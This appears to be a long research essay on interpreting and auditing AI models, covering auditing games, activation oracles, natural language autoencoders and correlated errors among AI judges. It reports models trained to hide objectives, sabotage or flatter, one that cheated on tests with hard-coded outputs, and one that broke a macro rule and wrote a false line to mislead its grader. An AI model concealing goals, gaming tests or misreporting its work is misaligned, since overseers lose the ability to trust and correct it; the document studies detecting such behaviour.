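Suppose a debate about a neural network ends at the statement "this feature responds to law and government in Texas". The judge cannot check this the way a proof assistant checks a step, because the feature will probably be active on some unrelated text and inactive on some text that fits. As with the previous-token head that Haklay and colleagues examined, whether the label is true depends on how often a component must behave as described for the label to apply.

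The two models could settle this by agreeing on a threshold, for example that the feature must be active on at least 90% of matching texts. The judge could then run the subject model on 100 such texts and count how often the feature is active, with a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. The two models would also have to agree on how to choose the texts, because the opponent could find exceptions to almost any label and the model defending the label could avoid them. Random texts are fairer, but they would rarely reveal a mistake like the one in the label "the years 2000 and 2001". One solution is to let the opponent propose a category of texts, such as sentences that mention 2001, and then draw random examples from it.

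Claims about causes are often easier to test, because an explanation can predict a specific output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers write the explanation as a simple algorithm and match each of its internal variables to part of the subject model's activations. They make the same change in the algorithm and the model, and measure how closely the outputs agree. For the Dallas sentence, replacing Texas with California should make both output "Sacramento". A judge only has to compare two words, and agents that study circuits already run many interventions of this kind.

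This measure assumes that different variables correspond to separate parts of the activations, which may not be true of real networks. If two variables share some activations, changing one also disturbs the other, so a correct explanation could fail the test.

Halving also works less well when every step is only approximately right. Suppose an explanation predicts a value of 50 where the subject model computes 60, and the difference of 10 is spread evenly over 1,048,576 steps. Each step is then off by about 0.00001. After 20 halvings, the judge reaches a single step whose error anyone would accept as rounding, so the judge finds no false step even though the final prediction is clearly wrong. Gross and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their small errors were mostly harmless, but they could not prove it.

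Running the subject model can still settle a dispute like this, because the judge can compare 50 with 60 directly. The comparison shows that the explanation is wrong on that input, but not where the error is. If the explanation predicts the right value on a large random sample of inputs, a person has good reason to rely on its predictions for similar inputs without reading any of the steps. Accurate predictions don't establish that the explanation describes the mechanism correctly, because a wrong account could make the same predictions.

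Such tests give the weakest support to claims that something never happens, such as "no other part of the network affects this answer" or "the model never acts on this goal". An opponent can refute such a claim with one counterexample, but failing to find one may only mean that the opponent did not search well enough. A proof would establish the claim, and ARC's estimates would at least give the probability that it is true. But so far the proofs cover only very small networks, and the estimates work best on networks that have not learned anything.

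## What people can do with AI-assisted explanations, and whether they understand

Even if nobody can check an explanation completely, people can judge it by what it helps them do. Researchers mostly test this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other people or AI agents try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often investigators succeed with and without a particular kind of explanation.

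### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused it, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on documents about an invented research paper. The paper listed 52 preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, which was that it exploited known errors in reward models.

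Three of four human teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger set of audits. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of this gain could come simply from having more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently 13% of the time, four of them will include at least one success about 43% of the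 time:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

The article describes training-data search and interpretability tools as most important to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the documents about the invented paper. It may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

Another of Anthropic's agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with test models, and a person then had to review the many transcripts that looked concerning. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person also worked with an auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Random guessing would sort all five models correctly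 only about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

### Explanations compared with ordinary questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

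An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. A successful audit could therefore still leave a person with ten hypotheses to test.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
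|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of another agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |

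The three best tools change how the investigator prompts the model rather than examining its internals. A second AI model supplies a large variety of prompts, and without them the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped with only some of the models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on conversations. For models with the stronger protection, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

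Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One model criticised proposed AI regulation but not other regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. Labels from a sparse autoencoder mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools, so looking inside the model helped but wasn't necessary.

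The agent could also reach the wrong conclusion when it had good evidence. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The autoencoder's labels mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a direct clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use a tool's evidence the tool-to-agent gap.

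The raw output of the autoencoder and the oracle was too long and noisy even for the AI agent to use directly, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. For the autoencoder, a language model kept only places in the text where the active features shared a theme. This removes noise, but it could also remove a single important feature that is active among unrelated ones.

### Finding the motive without the training data

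Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the pairs of models that turn activations into text and back, on the same model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not mention the invented paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the NLA, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that clearly represented the motive.

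This is an advantage over questioning the model, which had learned to conceal the motive. But an agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also chose a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to try several.

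The NLA mainly helped agents connect the model's odd behaviours to the motive, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search the data from the model's first stage of training, which contained the invented paper, they often found the paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". In that case the NLA did not help and may have distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the first stage, apparently because they expected the problem to come from later training and searched there first. The NLA improved results for agents with the full data.

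### Faulty data behind a change of language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Anthropic's researchers investigated this before the model's release. In one conversation, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the answer, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

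The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose native language was the one it switched to. This led the researchers to think that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data like this.

The case is good evidence that an AI-written explanation can be useful, because it led to a claim that people could check without relying on the NLA. It is weaker evidence that the training data caused the switches. Anthropic's article says that it did, while the paper says only that the data supported the hypothesis. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test this directly. The case also lacked a comparison group of researchers working without the NLA, some of whom might have suspected mismatched translations from the behaviour alone.

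Another case, from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to check. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader. Reading the code shows that the line is false, but the only evidence of the motive comes from the NLA, so confirming the motive would take another method.

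### Where activation oracles failed

Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports tests of publicly released oracles for two Qwen3 models. In one set of 77 answers, a language model judged 49.4% to be vague or generic. Such answers are hard to disprove and give an investigator little to act on.

The most informative tests were designed so that the oracle could not succeed by repeating nearby text. In one, the subject model received either a complete problem or the same problem with a necessary fact missing. The researchers found 54 short passages, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur with either version and did not reveal whether anything was missing. For 53 of the 54 passages, the oracle gave the same verdict whichever version the model had received. It never correctly named the missing fact, and it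 reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

In another test, the model changed its answer because the user had stated a preference, but it never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The oracle distinguished these cases from normal ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked the oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written anything, it kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem.

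The oracle could sometimes answer without activations. The researchers asked about subjects that Chinese models censor, including the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a version of Qwen3, so it had already learned the relevant facts in training. On some prompts, it revealed more without activations than with them.

The oracles did better on narrower tasks. One detected a slight artificial change to the model's activations before the change was noticeable in the text. In another test, the oracle had to choose among four possible reasons why the model had changed its approach. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text. The test had 15 questions, so the difference was about three correct answers.

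The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, argues that the released oracles are unsuitable as general-purpose safety tools but that their problems can probably be fixed. The original paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), had already warned that the oracles often guess wrong, and it claimed success only in clean, controlled settings. *Building Better Activation Oracles* has since reported modest improvements from better training data.

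These results are consistent with the oracle's success at finding the bias against AI regulation. A planted behaviour may leave traces in many activations, and the agent could test the oracle's suggestions by questioning the model. But working out what confuses a model at one point in its reasoning requires a specific answer from a few activations.

### Who reads the explanation

In the NLA audit, one AI model wrote the descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them and wrote a report, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the report was right. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, and then used it for every report. The agreement on those 22 reports is partly due to the adjustment, so it is weak evidence of how often the judge was right on the others.

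Checking everything by hand would take a long time. With 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 attempts each, *AuditBench* involved about 11,600 investigations:

56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648

The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens in each. Assuming three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about seven working years to read them all, not counting the tools' output.

Researchers comparing tools can reasonably skip this reading, because they know the right answers and need only the success rates. In a real audit nobody knows the answers, so a person who receives a verdict such as "this model exploits errors in reward models" has to decide whether to believe it. A good report can make this easier by including a test that the person can repeat, such as asking the model for a recipe that should not contain chocolate and seeing that it adds chocolate anyway.

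None of these audits measured whether people could predict a model's behaviour better after reading an explanation of its activations. The closest evidence concerns models that explain their own answers without access to their activations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use such explanations to predict how the model would answer related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly, so the explanation is misleading if the model says they cannot. The explanations often led to wrong expectations, and those that sounded more plausible were not more accurate guides. An NLA might do better because it reads activations, but showing this would require a similar test with human readers.

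### A model that teaches its user

A person may learn more from a conversation than from a report. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that a language model explain itself as a good teacher would. Over many exchanges, it would track what the user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without being asked, and help the user form an accurate idea of how it works. The researchers value this understanding for its own sake as well as for the tasks it helps with.

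One example builds on work by Schut and colleagues, who used the chess program AlphaZero to teach grandmasters concepts that were new to human players. A language model with AlphaZero's abilities could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then introduce a new concept through puzzles just beyond the player's level.

Teaching helps with unfamiliar concepts. A report has to define every term that any reader might not know, while a teacher can explain only what a particular student is missing and return to a concept until it is familiar. But a person can still learn only a limited number of concepts. Someone who learned 20 every working day, or about 5,000 a year, would need 6,800 years to learn 34 million features. The teacher therefore has to decide which few thousand are worth learning, and the student can't evaluate that choice without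 knowing the rest.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up completeness and depends on a cooperative model. For models that might deceive their users, they generally recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with researchers changing the model's internal states while it explains what is happening, as surgeons talk with patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with each intervention. This might expose some lies, but a model could also give an honest but wrong explanation because it lacks accurate information about its own computation.

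*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that two people who ask different questions in conversation may come away with different explanations, which would make results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues accept that evaluation is difficult, and suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. Students of the same subject also learn it in different ways, which is not necessarily a problem if they can all answer new questions correctly afterwards. Researchers could test this by taking away the AI teacher and asking each user to predict the effects of interventions that the conversation did not cover.

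### Is there anything short enough to grasp?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They compare such models to other complex systems, which people often study through large-scale patterns instead of individual parts, and recommend studying AI the same way.

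A better interpreter would not overcome this objection if no short and accurate account exists. ARC's difficulty with a 432-weight network suggests that even small networks can be hard to explain fully. But the objection is strongest against explaining a whole network at once. The two-step account of the Dallas example leaves out a lot but is still useful for some questions. The practical issue is how many important questions have short answers like this, and nobody has a representative sample of important questions to measure this.

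Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the proposal for models that teach and helped supervise the tests of activation oracles. His own position partly avoids the issue. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues argue for judging methods by progress on concrete tasks and for trying simple methods first. By this standard, a method can produce an incomplete explanation as long as it beats ordinary questioning. *AuditBench* shows why this comparison matters, since an impressive-looking explanation could leave an investigator worse off than plain chat.

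Practical tests don't always measure understanding. An agent that finds the invented Oxford paper by searching the training data wins the auditing game without learning anything about the network's computation. Winning this way is fine if the goal is to find the flaw, but it would be a poor measure of whether anyone understands the model.

### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

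In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended beliefs that rest on other people's evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone. He argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. If the first is right, someone who has good reasons to trust an auditor can know that a model has a hidden motive without reading any of its activations.

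Understanding a mechanism requires more than knowing a true statement about it. Someone who has only heard that the model reaches "Austin" through Texas may know that this is true, but someone who understands the mechanism can also work out, without asking the interpreter again, that replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento". The difference shows up when people answer new questions, especially about what would happen if part of the computation changed.

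In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge about it. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. A network whose relevant explanation has a million statements is essentially opaque to people. An interpreter can help someone find any one of the statements, but not know them all. If a question depends on only five of them, however, the person may be able to know everything that matters for that question.

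For many purposes, it is enough to know what a model does without understanding how. A company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know whether the model sabotages its work, but does not need to trace the circuit responsible. Repairing a fault takes somewhat more understanding. To find the data behind the changes of language, the researchers needed a hypothesis about the cause that was specific enough to search for, but they did not need to know how the network had stored it.

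Understanding matters more when people have to anticipate situations that nobody has tested. They could ask an interpreter about each one, but only if it occurs to them to ask. Someone who understands why a model treats certain users as non-native speakers might suspect that it also changes its medical or legal advice for them. A report that only identifies the faulty training examples might not raise that suspicion. For a chess player who wants to learn AlphaZero's concepts, understanding is the goal, so being reliably told the best move is not enough.

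For the claim that a model has no hidden flaw, people currently have neither understanding nor strong testimony. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the model is flawed anyway is:

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

Here d is the share of flaws the auditor detects. With the best tool on one of the easier groups of models in *AuditBench*, d was 86.6%, so a clean result would reduce the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 1.5%. On the hardest group, d averaged 22.2% across tools, so a clean result would reduce the probability only to about 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is more like the models companies will need to audit.

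## Trusting an interpreter that is itself not understood

When an AI auditor reports that a model has no hidden flaw, people have to decide how much that report is worth. A simple argument concludes that it is worth nothing:

1. People should not rely on a model if they don't understand how it produces its outputs.
2. Nobody understands the interpreter any better than the subject model.
3. So the interpreter's reports are no reason to feel safer about the subject model.

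Having a second interpreter explain the first would not help, because people would then have to trust the second, and so on without end.

Some activation verbalizers are built from the subject model, so nobody understands them either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as copies of the subject model, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does the same with Qwen3-8B. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied four oracles that share all their weights with the subject model except for a small set added to each.

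### Whether trust requires understanding

People can sometimes reasonably rely on what they don't understand. They used mercury thermometers long before physicists could explain in detail why mercury expands. They could put a thermometer in melting ice and then in boiling water, check both readings, and rely on it for temperatures in between. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and Hardwig's physicists relied on colleagues in the same way. If the regress argument worked, it would also rule out relying on thermometers, doctors and colleagues.

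People could trust an interpreter based on its record on cases with known answers, and it may be easier to test than the subject model. A commercial language model writes code, gives medical advice and holds conversations, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. An interpreter that only labels features does one task, which researchers can test thousands of times without risk to anyone. People can therefore have much better evidence about the interpreter than about the subject model, even if they understand neither.

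But a record covers only the conditions in which people collected it. A mercury thermometer that is accurate between 0 and 100 °C is useless at −50 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Someone who knew how the thermometer worked could predict this failure, which its record would not reveal. People can trust an instrument within its tested range without understanding it, but understanding helps them judge how far beyond that range they can trust it.

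### Carrying a record over to other cases

Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of claims in descriptions of activations: claims about the input text, about the model's state at that point, and about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends. The first kind is the easiest to check, because people can read the conversation. But the interpreter is also least needed for these claims, since it can only outperform someone reading the conversation on questions that the conversation leaves open.

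Researchers know a model's hidden aims or unspoken beliefs only if they planted them, as they do with secret words. Planting secret words also guards against what *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers only from that text. In a test from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of a model, each with a different secret, received the same text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each.

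There is some evidence that an interpreter's good record carries over to new cases. *Activation Oracles* reports that even narrowly trained oracles can do well on tasks far from their training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject model, although reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest model they tested. Such transfer matters because auditors will often receive a fine-tuned model, and training a new verbalizer for each one would cost more than the audit.

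Other results are less encouraging. In the study by Torrielli and colleagues, accuracy differed roughly tenfold from one secret word to another, although the words were all hidden in much the same way. Accuracy also depended on which layer the activations came from. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. For three of the four oracles, the researchers tested several layers and used the best one. They could tell which was best because they knew the secret words, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim could not.

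Real aims may also differ from planted ones in ways that planted tests do not reveal. For instance, fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave a stronger trace than an aim that develops gradually over ordinary training. Suppose an interpreter detects 90% of the aims that resemble the planted ones and 30% of the others. If s is the share of real aims that resemble the planted ones, then:

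detection rate = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)

The rate is 78% if s is 0.8 and 42% if s is 0.2. More tests of the same kind would make the 90% figure more precise but would not help estimate s.

Even without known answers, researchers can get some evidence by checking whether a measurement changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. Such evidence still leaves the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe between identifying a state and explaining it.

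### Rare findings and false alarms

The value of an interpreter's record on known cases also depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, as when an interpreter mislabels a feature only because of the excerpts it happened to see. Shared errors occur when different models make the same mistake on the same case. An interpreter might also misreport deliberately, and then a good record would be little reassurance. Using several different models would reduce that risk without proving that they are trustworthy, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues about AI systems generally.

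Even if all errors are random, most of an interpreter's findings can be wrong. Suppose 1% of a network's features matter to a safety question. An interpreter flags 90% of these, but also 5% of the features that don't matter. The share of its flags that are right is:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

In a network with a million features, the interpreter would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 49,500. It would classify almost 95% of the features correctly, but any given flag would probably be a false alarm.

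A second test of equal quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first. The share of features flagged by both tests that really matter is:

(0.01 × 0.9²) / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 77%

Requiring two flags also means missing more of the features that matter, 19% instead of 10%. If people followed up every feature that either test flagged, they would miss only 1%, but they would have to examine about 106,000 features, of which only 9% would matter.

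### When models make the same mistakes

These improvements depend on the two tests making different mistakes. If two interpreters are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two interpreters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of the time, more than three times as often. In the example with a million features, a second test with the same correlation would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to only 22%, instead of the 77% expected with independent errors.

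Correlations this high occur among current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better, in cases where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together far more often than independent judges would be. On a second set, about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

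Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

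Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for the agreement expected from two accurate models:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The formula uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, better interpreters will make fewer mistakes, but a second interpreter will catch a smaller share of them.

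Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had models mark written answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that one way this can happen is when the judge would itself give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, and so marks that answer as correct. An interpreter that checks another interpreter's labels could approve a shared mistake in the same way.

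Adding more judges brings only limited benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges this correlated would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

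A majority vote can even do worse than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

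A high correlation between models' errors can overstate how much the models share faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But unexpected events make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters with no common faults would have correlated errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as possible causes of what the models share.

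Different people also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Replacing AI interpreters with a team of human readers would therefore not guarantee independent errors.

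None of these studies measured shared errors in interpreting activations. A correlation of 0.6 is a reasonable cause for caution, but the correlation between two interpreters' errors could be higher or lower.

### Judging one's own work

Shared errors are most likely when the same model writes an explanation and judges it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

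self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Because all the models ranked the same answers, a model could not get a large gap just by writing better ones.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the self-preference in earlier studies came from uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer. The researchers therefore checked how often the judge also preferred an equally bad answer from another model. On average, that preference accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

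Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the medical results. If judges ranked answers at random, weak answers would move up and strong ones would move down, but even the models with the best answers favoured their own. A model could do this without recognising its own answers, because it probably writes the kind of answer it would rate highly. It may therefore rate its own mistakes as strengths.

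Claude models filled every role in the NLA audit of the model with a hidden objective, from the subject model to the judge of the reports. The researchers knew the right answer, so errors shared by the models are unlikely to have decided the overall result. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have a known answer to check against.

### Confidence scores for activation oracles

An interpreter that makes many errors would still be useful if it could indicate which of its answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with 20 secret words and four oracles, using 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method.

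They used two measures. The calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share of answers that are right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

An error of 0 would mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range across the four oracles:

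| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
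| Choice from a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one case, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Measuring confidence by agreement among 20 samples instead gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

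Choosing from a list worked best. When an oracle's free answer was wrong, often a generic word such as "secret", the oracle still picked the right word from a list in a third to a half of cases. So oracles can extract more information than their free answers contain. But someone looking for a hidden aim usually has no list of candidates and no known examples for adjusting the scores. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that auditors in this position first check the most confident answers by hand, measuring confidence by either agreement or the probability of the answer word.

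Agreement among samples helps detect random errors, because an oracle that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. It can't reveal consistent errors, so an oracle that always mistakes one hidden aim for another would get a high agreement score for a wrong answer.

### What each remedy catches

Planted cases can reveal both random and shared errors, because the experimenters, not another model, supply the right answer. They are also the only direct source for figures such as the 90% and 5% in the example above. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share before combining their votes. NLAs named secret words much better than they identified a tendency to give bad advice, so testing on secret words alone would have made them look too good. For hidden aims, researchers could plant several kinds, adjust the interpreter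 on some and test it on the others, though even a varied set might not resemble a real aim.

The other remedies check individual findings. The next table returns to the network with a million features, 10,000 of which matter, and shows what remains when people keep only flags that pass a second check:

| Second check | Flags that matter | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
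| None | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Equally good interpreter, independent errors | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| Equally good interpreter, error correlation 0.6 | 8,640 | 30,690 | 22% |
| Weaker interpreter, error correlation 0.07 | 6,039 | 23,985 | 20% |
| Intervention on the subject model | 4,500 | 2,475 | 65% |

The last row shows the result if an intervention has the predicted effect for half of the features that matter and 5% of the others. The half is based on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who changed a rhyme by editing an NLA description in about half of their attempts. The 5% is only an assumption. With these figures, an intervention is much more informative than a second interpreter that shares the first one's errors.

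Interventions can catch errors that interpreters share, because the subject model's output does not depend on what any interpreter expects. If every interpreter wrongly believes that a feature represents California, switching it on will still not produce "Sacramento". Interventions also stop the regress, because a person can see the result without consulting another model. This works only if someone fixes the prediction in advance and the result is easy to read. If an interpreter both designs the experiment and decides what the result means, the same mistake can affect both steps.

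A failed intervention is weak evidence against a claim, because the edit may have been faulty. With the figures in the table, 9% of the flags that failed the check would still matter.

A second interpreter can catch random errors and mistakes particular to the first, but it may not be independent just because it comes from another company. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between leading models and small open ones, the average was only 0.07. The error rates of these two groups differ so much that the correlation could not have been much above 0.5, but 0.07 is still low.

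The small models were also less accurate, averaging 66% compared with 89% for the leading ones. The weaker interpreter in the table is also 66% accurate, so it improves the flags very little even though its errors are nearly independent. Low accuracy is a problem in a vote too. Adding five small models to the six leading ones gave the group more independent information, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

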